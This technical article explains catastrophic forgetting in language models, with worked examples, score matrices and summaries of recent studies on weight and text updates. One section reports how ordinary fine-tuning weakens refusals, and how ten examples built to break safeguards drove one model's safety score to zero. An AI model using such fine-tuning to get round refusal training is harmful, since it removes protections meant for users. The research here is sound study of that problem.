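# Catastrophic forgetting and limits on regressions in language-model systems that keep learning

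## How language-model systems keep learning and how their losses are measured

Continual learning is learning from a sequence of tasks or data while the system stays in use, without retraining from scratch each time. Systems that run on large language models do this after release. A company trains its model further on what users did with it, or an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a file system) keeps notes and rereads them later. Any such update can cause a regression, meaning that the system gets worse at something it did well before. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier ability caused by later learning.

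Developers can limit forgetting during training, for instance with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. They can also update a copy of the system, test it, and refuse to release it if it has lost too much. The rule for refusing is called an acceptance criterion. Both methods require developers to know where the system stores what it learns and to measure how much it has lost.

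### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the system picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, or parameters, which are a very large set of numbers, so changing the weights changes the probabilities for the same text.

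Training adjusts the weights, and for that it needs a measure of error, the loss function. For language models this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text above continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53, because the model thought that word unlikely. A batch of training text with T tokens has the average loss

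L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ ln p_θ(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t)

where θ stands for all the weights together.

Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. An algorithm called backpropagation first works backwards through the network and finds, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient, ∇L. Each weight then moves a little way against its own slope:

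θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.01, a weight whose slope is 0.5 decreases by 0.005. Developers repeat this update over many batches. Reinforcement learning uses a reward for the model's output instead of a known next token, but it still changes the weights by gradient steps.

The formula uses no data from outside the batch. When a model trains on legal contracts, the steps change its weights to lower its loss on contracts, even if those weights also helped it answer chemistry questions.

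### Weight updates and text updates

A weight update changes the trained parameters. In full fine-tuning, gradient descent adjusts all of them, which is expensive for a large model. The common cheaper method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) writes as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

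If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that scales the addition. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. A developer can remove the adapter and recover W₀ exactly. While the adapter is attached, however, it alters the result for every input that passes through the matrix, so freezing W₀ does not protect against regressions.

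The alternative is to leave the weights alone and change the text that the model reads. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the context and the activations (the intermediate values that the network computes for that input), but not the weights. The model can still get better at a task this way, for example from a few solved problems at the top of the prompt. This is usually called in-context learning. The effect ends with the conversation unless something outside the model saves the text and supplies it again next time.

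That something is the harness: everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, including prompts, tools, memory and control code. A text update edits the harness. It might rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before anything the user types), add an entry to a memory, store a working procedure as a skill file, or change the code that decides when to call which tool. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from a group that signs as the CLE Team, puts both kinds of update into one formula:

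(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is again the weights, s is whatever the harness retains, e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into an update. A weight update changes θ, while a text update changes only s. Technical papers often call these parametric and non-parametric updates.

People can read a text update and undo it by restoring the old file. The update has an effect only when the harness loads it into the context, whereas a change to the weights is in effect for every answer. Learning through text is still limited. The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of model and harness, all with frozen weights, on 120 workplace tasks of five levels each, in which later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 47.67% of the levels, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. That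 figure counts levels passed, so it is evidence about gaining from experience but provides little evidence about forgetting.

### Propose, test and accept

Whichever part of the system changes, a careful developer checks the change before applying it. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide the process among three components. A solver does the tasks. A proposer, often a language model that has read the solver's failures, produces a changed version, called the candidate. A gate then compares the candidate with the incumbent, the version now in use, and decides whether to accept it. An accepted candidate becomes the incumbent for the next round. Otherwise the old incumbent stays and the proposer tries again. Gao and colleagues have harness edits in mind, but a gate can judge new weights in the same way.

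A greedy gate, the simplest kind, accepts a candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent on a fixed set of test items. Other gates impose further conditions. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper on a research agent that revises its own written advice, records a decision by one of these gates. The candidate scored 0.944 on the first group of tasks, compared with 0.927 for the incumbent, and both scored a perfect 1.000 on the second group. A greedy gate would have accepted the candidate, but this gate rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much to run as the incumbent, and the limit was 1.5 times.

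A gate chooses among versions by their scores on a set of selection items, and the winner's score tends to be too high. Every score on a finite test is partly luck, so a gate that keeps the highest scorer tends to keep a lucky one. An unbiased estimate needs held-out items, which play no part in producing or choosing candidates. Hu and Tang (2026) measured the gap between the two scores in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites per round, with a greedy gate that used the same selection items in every round, and they held out another 600 items for checking. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out items. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Much of the steady progress in a log of accepted updates can therefore be limited to the selection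 items.

Some products already run loops like this on live use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates the weights of its coding model Composer in a cycle that takes about five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites to look for "significant regressions" and releases it if the results are good. It sometimes releases several versions in one day. Comparing versions on live users, the company found that edits by Composer 1.5 stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues do not state how large a regression has to be to stop a release.

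Anthropic's agent platform has a counterpart for text. Agents write to a memory store as they work, and over many sessions it accumulates duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for a feature still in research preview, describes a "dream" as a job in which a Claude model reads the store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a second, reorganised store. The job never alters the original, so the developer can inspect the result before using or discarding it. Developers can also skip the inspection and let the memory update automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). In the loop's terms, the old store is the incumbent, the new one is the candidate, and the gate is the developer's review of the text, if there is one. A reviewer can see that an entry is missing, but has to run earlier tasks again to find out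 whether the agent now does worse on them.

### The score matrix and backward transfer

Researchers have a standard way of reading the scores from retesting a system on old tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) set it out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, after observing that most work on sequences of tasks reported only the average score across tasks. Suppose a system learns T tasks in sequence, one per stage, and the experimenter tests it on all T tasks after each stage. The scores form a matrix in which R(i,j) is the score on task j after stage i. Row i contains the system's scores on every task after stage i, and column j contains its scores on task j after each stage. R(j,j) is the score on task j just after the system learned it.

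Backward transfer is the average change from that point to the end:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ [R(T,j) − R(j,j)], for j from 1 to T−1

The sum excludes the last task because no learning follows it. A positive value means later learning improved performance on earlier tasks, and a negative value means forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call large negative values catastrophic forgetting.

In a hypothetical example, a system learns three tasks, one per stage. After stage one, it scores 0.80 on the first task. After stage two, it scores 0.70 on the first and 0.75 on the second. After stage three, it scores 0.55 on the first, 0.65 on the second and 0.85 on the third. It scores 0.20 on any task it has not yet learned.

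| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After stage 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| After stage 3 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The change on task 1 is 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25, and on task 2 it is 0.65 − 0.75 = −0.10. Backward transfer is the mean of the two, −0.175. The overall score in the last column still rises at every stage, from 0.40 to 0.68, because each new task adds more than the old ones lose. Somebody who follows only that column would miss these losses, including the 25-percentage-point drop in accuracy for users who rely on task 1.

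The same thing happens in real experiments. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. A network with a separate input layer for each version, trained with five passes over the data, reached an average accuracy of 0.59 and a backward transfer of −0.28. A set of 20 small networks, one per version, averaged 0.56 after a single pass. Its backward transfer was zero because the networks shared no weights that later training could change. The first network looks slightly better by average accuracy alone. When two models have similar averages, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato prefer the one with the higher backward transfer.

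Backward transfer is also an average, so a gain of 0.10 on one old task cancels a loss of 0.10 on another. Reading each column separately shows both changes. A language model can do many things before its first update, so *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adds a row 0 to the matrix with the base model's scores. If the base model in the example had scored 0.90 on task 3, stage three would have lowered its score by 0.05 on the task it was training for. Backward transfer omits this loss because it measures change from R(j,j) and excludes the last task.

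The matrix is built only from scores, so it works for both weight updates and text updates. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* applies it to both, with Qwen3-8B learning tool use, then questions about financial reports, then biology. One of the methods was GEPA, in which a language model reflects on failures and rewrites the system prompt to improve it. In the second stage, GEPA raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%. After the biology stage, accuracy on those questions had fallen almost to its level before any training, even though no weights had changed.

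A single benchmark score after one round of updating cannot show losses from later rounds. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, ran two rounds of optimisation on hard command-line tasks, adding new tasks before the second. They tested an optimiser called Meta Harness, which edits an agent's control code. Before the second round, its agent had a pass rate of 68.2% on the old and new tasks combined. After the second round, in which the optimiser could learn from all of those tasks, the rate fell to 59.1%. Despite this drop, the agent scored 64.6% on the paper's summary measure, the mean of three pass rates over the two rounds, compared with 58.7% for an unoptimised agent. The exact figures deserve some caution because each task ran only twice per agent and the three researchers work for RELAI, whose competing optimiser came out ahead.

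## Catastrophic forgetting in trained weights

Researchers can measure forgetting by a rise in loss as well as by a fall in test scores. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) defines it as the rise in the old task's loss between the end of training on that task and the end of training on the next:

F = L_old(θ_after) − L_old(θ_before)

Forgetting makes F positive and backward transfer negative. Researchers have not agreed on a value of F above which forgetting counts as catastrophic, but they usually reserve the word for losses that are both sudden and large.

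### The first experiments

The term comes from psychology, where researchers in the 1980s used small neural networks as models of human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported training such a network on the 17 sums that add one to a digit or a digit to one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 corresponding sums with two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, the share of correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by 15 trials it was zero. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment in detail.

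McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on a task that Barnes and Underwood had given to people. Volunteers memorised pairs, each made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, then learned to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. They forgot the first pairs gradually, whereas the network lost them almost at once. The network learned all the pairs when training mixed the two sets, so it had enough capacity for both, and the order of training caused the loss.

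Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. He also found a problem that McCloskey and Cohen had not reported, which was that the networks did not steadily improve at distinguishing studied items from new ones as they learned more, and sometimes got worse. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one that started with some material already learned, but none solved both problems.

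French traces catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also allows a network to generalise. A table that stored each answer separately would never lose one to a later entry, but it could not answer a question that was not already in it. French also reports McRae and Hetherington's finding that, in domains with a lot of regular structure, catastrophic interference disappeared if the network had first trained on a random sample from the domain. Language models begin with an enormous amount of such training, but they can still forget abruptly.

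### Why direction matters as well as distance

A short derivation shows how training on one task damages another. Suppose that training on the old task has reached a minimum of its loss, at weights θ*. For a small change Δ in the weights, the old loss is approximately

L_old(θ* + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ*) + ∇L_old(θ*)·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves upward as the weights move away from θ*. The middle term is zero because the gradient is zero at a minimum. A step of gradient descent on the new task sets Δ = −ηg, where g is the gradient of the new loss. Substituting this gives

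L_old(θ* − ηg) − L_old(θ*) ≈ (η²/2)·gᵀHg

In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state this result as a proposition. It requires that η is small and that the old loss is twice differentiable at the starting weights and has a local minimum there.

The quantity gᵀHg is easier to interpret after splitting g into perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature λᵢ. If gᵢ is the part of g that lies along direction i, then

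gᵀHg = Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ²

A short step in a sharply curved direction can raise the old loss far more than a much longer step through flat directions, where λᵢ is close to zero. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) cites earlier measurements in which most of a trained network's curvatures were near zero. The weights of such a network could move in many directions while barely raising the old loss. Ordinary training does not favour those directions, because the new loss contains no information about H.

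A developer who knows only how far the weights have moved can still bound the damage, at least for small changes. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) uses the largest curvature, λ_max:

F ≤ ½λ_max‖Δ‖²

Its measurements on a language model agree with the bound in one respect. Training on the safety dataset SaferDialogues led to a flatter minimum and less forgetting than training on other safety datasets.

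The approximation has limits because real models are rarely at an exact minimum for every ability that their users care about. Away from a minimum, the term −η∇L_old·g usually matters most for a small step. It raises the old loss if the two tasks' gradients point in opposite directions, and lowers it if they point in similar directions, so training on one task can improve another.

Another limit of the quadratic formula is distance from the starting weights. It explains how one step does damage, but it is a poor basis for predicting the outcome of thousands of steps. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) applies it only to a single optimiser step or a short adaptation that stays near the starting weights. Over a full training run, both the gradient and the curvature can change. For several sets of image-recognition tasks, *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*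 (2022) measured the old loss's curvature along the next task's gradient and added up these values for different task orders. The orders with the highest total had the least forgetting, which the one-step formula would not predict.

### A two-weight example

An imaginary model with only two weights, a and b, makes the calculation concrete. Its losses on the old and new tasks are

L_old = ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

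L_new = ½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²)

Training on the old task ended at (0, 0), where the old loss is zero. The old loss has a curvature of 10 along a and 0.1 along b, so the old task is 100 times as sensitive to a as to b. The new loss is equally sensitive to both weights and is lowest at (1, 1).

At the start, the gradient of the new loss is (−1, −1), which gives gᵀHg = 10 + 0.1 = 10.1. One step with η = 0.1 moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1) and raises the old loss by ½ × 0.01 × 10.1 = 0.0505. The change in a causes 0.05 of that rise, or 99%, and the equal change in b causes 0.0005. A step of the same length entirely along b would have raised the old loss by 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a step entirely along a.

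If training continues with the same step size, the losses change as follows:

| Steps on the new task | Value of both a and b | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.0505 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 3.90 |
| Full training | 1 | 0 | 5.05 |

Full training moves the weights ten times as far as the first step and does 100 times as much damage, because the damage grows with the square of the distance. The old loss in this example is exactly quadratic, so the formula holds at any distance.

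The damage in the example starts slowly and builds up, but large language models sometimes lose most of their accuracy on an old task early in training on a new one. This suggests a cause other than the gradual destruction of knowledge.

### Erased knowledge and inaccessible knowledge

Loss on old tasks rises when training destroys knowledge, but it also rises when the knowledge survives and the model stops using it. Researchers tried to tell these cases apart soon after the first experiments. According to French, Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn old material. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, so some trace must have remained. Later experiments found cases in which relearning was harder.

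Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, introduced the current name, "spurious forgetting", for forgetting in which knowledge becomes inaccessible. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on data about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the earlier questions fell from almost 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of the final stage.

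To find out whether the model still had the facts, they took copies of it from different points in training. They trained each copy once through half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Because the halves did not overlap, this training could restore the habit of answering such questions but could not supply the facts in the test. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and those from the end of training to 96%. Almost all of the sudden drop was therefore a failure to use knowledge that the model still had. However, the repair needed a large amount of old data, which a developer may no longer have.

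In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism for this kind of failure. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B. Group A's answers, such as home towns and employers, came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's came from the other half. The model then trained on new people whose answers all came from group B's half, and it saw no more facts about group A. Its recall of group A collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new people, and later declined slowly.

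The collapse happened because the new facts all used the same half of the answers, so early in training they all pushed the model toward that half. Questions about different people have similar wording, so this push also shifted the model's internal representations of the old facts, all in roughly the same direction. The model then ranked answers from that half above group A's answers, although it could still tell the individual facts in group A apart. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

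The recovery depends on normalisation layers, which hold each internal representation at a fixed overall size. A large shift shared across facts therefore leaves less room for the details of each one. This does little harm while the model is still getting the new facts wrong. Once it has learned them individually, it needs those details, and further training undoes the shift. The slow decline instead comes from many small changes to individual facts, which accumulate because training does not reverse them. Palit and colleagues call only this slow decline catastrophic.

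Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on facts it already knew from ordinary text. When they trained it on new facts about invented people with randomly assigned attributes, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. Recall did not recover when the new facts matched real products with their manufacturers. In both cases, they could restore most of the old facts by removing the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This agrees with the two-weight example's point that a few directions can account for most of the damage. The edit also made the model forget some of the new facts, and the experiment covered only one pretrained model.

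### Twenty facts in sequence

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested repeated updates by writing 20 invented facts, one after another, into Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next, so every update acted on weights that earlier updates had already changed.

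The experiment compared training on the same statement repeated in two formats with training on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and answers, and consequences of the fact. The test questions were new to the model and required it to state a fact, apply it or combine it with other knowledge. Under the main, strict grading, an answer had to reach the exact conclusion required.

After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts, compared with 46% when it was trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

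A further experiment separated the effect of how a fact is first learned from the effect of what comes after it. O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the model, followed by ten others, and then tested the model on the original fact. They repeated this for 24 original facts and obtained these accuracies:

| | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
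| Original fact as a repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact as varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How well the original fact survived depended on the later training, and how the model first learned the fact made almost no difference. This may be partly because repeated statements moved the weights further than varied examples did over the same number of steps. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference.

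They also tried to reduce interference by pushing each new adapter toward directions perpendicular to those of the earlier adapters. This cut the measured overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7%, compared with 44.4% without the constraint, a difference too small to establish a benefit. One possible explanation, suggested by the curvature formula, is that the old loss can rise sharply even in a direction perpendicular to every previous update.

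O'Neill and colleagues then looked for traces of the facts that the model had apparently lost. For a sentence stating each fact, they measured how much the log-probability rose between the original model and the model just after it learned the fact, and how much of that gain remained later. Across three runs, repeated-statement training produced 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact. In those cases, a median of 69% of the gain remained. About 69% of the wrong answers (225 of 327) contained material from a fact that the model had learned later.

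This is weaker evidence of survival than the recovery test by Zheng and colleagues, because O'Neill and colleagues did not recover the lost answers. A model can assign a sentence a higher probability than before and still fail to produce its content when asked, which is why O'Neill and colleagues call their evidence indirect. Their updates also did broader damage. After updates on 20 facts with varied examples, the model's average score on a 100-item test of mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. However, the model could still use most of the facts when it read them, answering 77.4% of the harder questions correctly with the relevant fact back in the prompt.

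### Other reasons why an old score changes

A model may still know the answer but write it in a different form. If fine-tuning teaches it to reply in full sentences, a test that accepts only a single letter will mark correct answers as wrong. Regrading the replies by content reveals the mistake. Changes in form can also raise a score. When Palit and colleagues began training OLMo 2 1B on documents full of new facts, its recall of old facts rose slightly before it collapsed. The documents had made the model more likely to continue a sentence with an answer, so it produced some answers it had already ranked above the alternatives.

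A model should sometimes stop giving an old answer. If a company appoints a new chief executive, an updated model should no longer give the previous one's name. A test with the old answer key will count this as a regression until someone updates the key.

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn while keeping everything it has already learned. In the score matrix, this loss lowers R(j,j), the score on task j just after training on it, whereas forgetting lowers the scores on task j after training on later tasks.

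### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Later training can weaken this behaviour even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often this happens. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five ordinary datasets: two of general instructions and one each of coding instructions, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Each run lasted only 200 steps. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

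The effect depended on the type of data. Alpaca, one of the general instruction datasets, raised compliance with the harmful requests in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. The mathematics and medical data usually changed compliance by only a few points, but the mathematics data raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests, and after full fine-tuning on the instruction datasets it complied with 54% to 84%.

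Cao and colleagues then examined whether the models had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to make this distinction in each original model, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions. A few tokens later, just before the model began its answer, the typical separation was 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

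The information was still present, but it no longer led as reliably to a refusal. A probe can detect information that the model does not use, so this is evidence of where the change occurs but does not prove its cause. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. If so, safety training is easy to damage and also easy to restore.

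Zheng and colleagues had already found that a model's safety can be easy to restore, though in their case the model had been trained on examples designed to break its safeguards. Training on ten of these examples lowered the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%.

A developer will make that repair only after noticing the damage, which a test on the new task would not reveal. Testing refusals in a single trial run may also miss it. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times with LoRA, changing only the random seed. In 4 of the 40 combinations, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others did not. All of these runs used supervised fine-tuning, which tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

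## The trade-off between stability and plasticity

A developer could prevent every regression by never updating the system, but then it would learn nothing. Stability is how well a system keeps old abilities, and plasticity is how readily it gains new ones. Backward transfer measures only stability. It is zero both for a system that learned every task and forgot none, and for a system that never changed.

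### Grossberg's dilemma

Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, named this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma. In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (1984), he asked how a system can resist changes in its surroundings that do not affect its success and still adapt quickly to those that do. He wanted "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". McCloskey and Cohen reported their forgetting experiment five years later.

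One of Grossberg's examples is how adults reach for things they see. The link between eye and hand adapts rapidly when someone puts on prism glasses that invert the view, even though it usually seems fixed. Since it can change that fast, something must normally prevent it from changing in response to every signal. Grossberg argued that a single cell cannot separate the signals that matter from the rest, because relevance depends on how the whole system behaves. Gradient descent has a similar limit, because the slope for each weight is calculated from only the current batch.

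Grossberg introduced his own solution to the stability-plasticity dilemma, adaptive resonance theory, in 1976. Its networks update a stored category when an input matches it well enough, and otherwise search for another category or start a new one. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, likens later fixes for networks trained by backpropagation to the epicycles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system. In his view, these fixes leave the underlying fault in place. Language models are also trained by backpropagation, so their developers still face the dilemma.

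### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

The argument that it is unavoidable has three premises:

- Old and new tasks use the same weights.
- They need different values of those weights.
- The network has no spare capacity in which to hold both.

If all three premises are true, a system that already does as well as it can on both tasks can improve on one only by getting worse at the other. Each premise is false in some cases.

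Related tasks can need similar changes to the weights. Suppose training on the old task in the two-weight example had stopped early, at a = −0.5 and b = 0. Four steps on the new task with η = 0.1 would then lower the new loss from 1.63 to 0.70 and the old loss from 1.25 to 0.007, because both tasks need a larger a at first. The tasks conflict only once a passes zero. Even when learning two tasks in sequence causes severe interference, some setting of the weights may suit both. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both sets of word pairs when it trained on a mix of them.

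With separate modules, tasks no longer share weights. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained 20 small networks, one per task, and these forgot nothing. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews several designs of this type and their drawbacks. PackNet, for example, prunes a network after each task, freezes the weights it keeps and leaves the rest for later tasks, so it gradually uses up a fixed supply of weights. Other designs add a module for each new task, so the model grows. The system must also choose which module to use, and it cannot correct a frozen module when its knowledge goes out of date.

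Added capacity helps only if a lack of capacity caused the forgetting. *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory*, a paper on models of long-term memory, distinguishes a network that has too much to store from one that could store everything but receives it in sequence. More capacity gives the first network more space, but does not by itself stop the second from overwriting what it has learned. Meinert and colleagues cite a case from Anand and Precup in which capacity is not the problem. The learners in that study keep a separate table entry for the value of each action in each situation. When conditions change, such a learner must either overwrite its old estimates or keep them and be less accurate under the new conditions. A larger table would not help it predict which estimates will be useful again.

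The trade-off is therefore avoidable for some pairs of tasks, but avoiding it often requires more resources. Meinert and colleagues point out that replaying all past experience or keeping one model per task can make a system look stable while its storage, size or computation keeps growing.

### The frontier in the two-weight example

When two tasks do conflict, a developer can choose how much the old one should count. In the two-weight example, instead of minimising the new loss alone, the developer could minimise

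L_new + c·L_old

where c is zero or positive, and a larger c gives the old task more weight. Setting the slopes of this sum to zero gives

a = 1/(1 + 10c) and b = 1/(1 + 0.1c)

Four values of c lead to these results:

| c | a | b | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.615 |

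As c grows, a falls back toward zero long before b does, because the old task is 100 times as sensitive to a as to b. The first increase in c protects the old task with little harm to the new one. Raising c from 0 to 0.1 lowers the old loss by 3.75 and raises the new loss by only 0.125. Raising it from 1 to 10 lowers the old loss by just 0.07 and raises the new loss by another 0.198.

These results lie on the frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither loss can fall without a rise in the other. At each of them

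∇L_new = −c∇L_old

For any positive c, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. The constant c sets the ratio between these changes. At c = 1, a small decrease in the old loss comes with an equal increase in the new loss.

Ordinary training does not follow the frontier. Starting from (0, 0), four steps on the new task alone give a new loss of 0.43 and an old loss of 0.60. The result for c = 1 has a slightly lower new loss and about one-seventh of the old loss, so most of the forgetting was avoidable.

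Comparing methods by a single result each can be misleading, because a method may forget less only because it has learned less. Stopping after one step on the new task leaves the old loss at 0.05 and the new loss at 0.81, while the penalty with c = 0.1 leaves them at 1.30 and 0.125. At c = 10, the penalty gives lower losses on both tasks than the single step does. A fair comparison requires running each method at many settings, such as different values of c or numbers of steps, and comparing the resulting curves of old loss against new loss. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much old loss the developer will tolerate.

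### Four updates in a bounded space

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both stability and plasticity in a language model whose weights could move only within fixed limits. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, which takes four bits per weight. Values that round to the same level form a cell. Liu and colleagues trained each weight only within its cell, so that rounding the updated model reproduced the original compressed file exactly.

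The room for learning is the distance from a weight's current position to the nearer wall of its cell. Each update starts where the last one ended, so on average the room shrinks. Liu and colleagues wrote four sets of 500 facts into Qwen3-1.7B, one set after another, and tested its recall of every set so far:

| After update | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Room left (first row = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
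| 1 | 50.9% | | | | 100% |
| 2 | 33.5% | 42.7% | | | 83% |
| 3 | 19.9% | 17.5% | 35.8% | | 68% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 29.7% | 56% |

After three more updates, the model retained 31% of its original recall of the first set. It also learned less with each update, with recall of the newest set falling from 50.9% to 29.7%. A system can therefore have both poor stability and poor plasticity.

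Each of the last three updates left about 82.5% of the room that it found, and the amount learned fell by a similar factor. If this continued indefinitely, the total ever learned would be a geometric series:

50.9% × (1 + 0.825 + 0.825² + …) = 50.9% / (1 − 0.825) ≈ 291%

That is about 1,450 facts, before subtracting any that the model later forgets.

The shrinking space in each cell was only part of the cause. In a longer run with six sets, recall of the newest set fell from 54.8% to 18.2%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the run with a method that kept all of each cell available throughout, recall still fell from 54.6% to 27.1%, about three quarters of the earlier decline.

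The four sets had no people or things in common, but they came from one generator and shared a template and vocabulary. The results measure interference between similar facts and give no evidence about moving between subjects, such as from chemistry to contract law. The four-update run also used only one model and a compressed file that the researchers made themselves. On a file published by someone else, the amount learned per unit of room rose over six updates, so the total of 291% should not be applied to other systems.

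Replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training data for a new one, had a larger effect than anything else tested. When half of the training material for each new set came from earlier sets, the model kept 84.8% of its original recall of the first set after five more updates, compared with 19.3% without replay. Replay reduced recall of the new set most clearly at the second update, from 45.8% to 38.1%. By the sixth update, recall of the new set was 18.5% with replay and 18.2% without. Average recall across all 3,000 facts ended at 31.0% with replay and 12.6% without, so the run without replay was far from the best achievable trade-off. Training on all the facts at once gave 61.2% recall, so even with replay the model reached only about half of what this training method could achieve.

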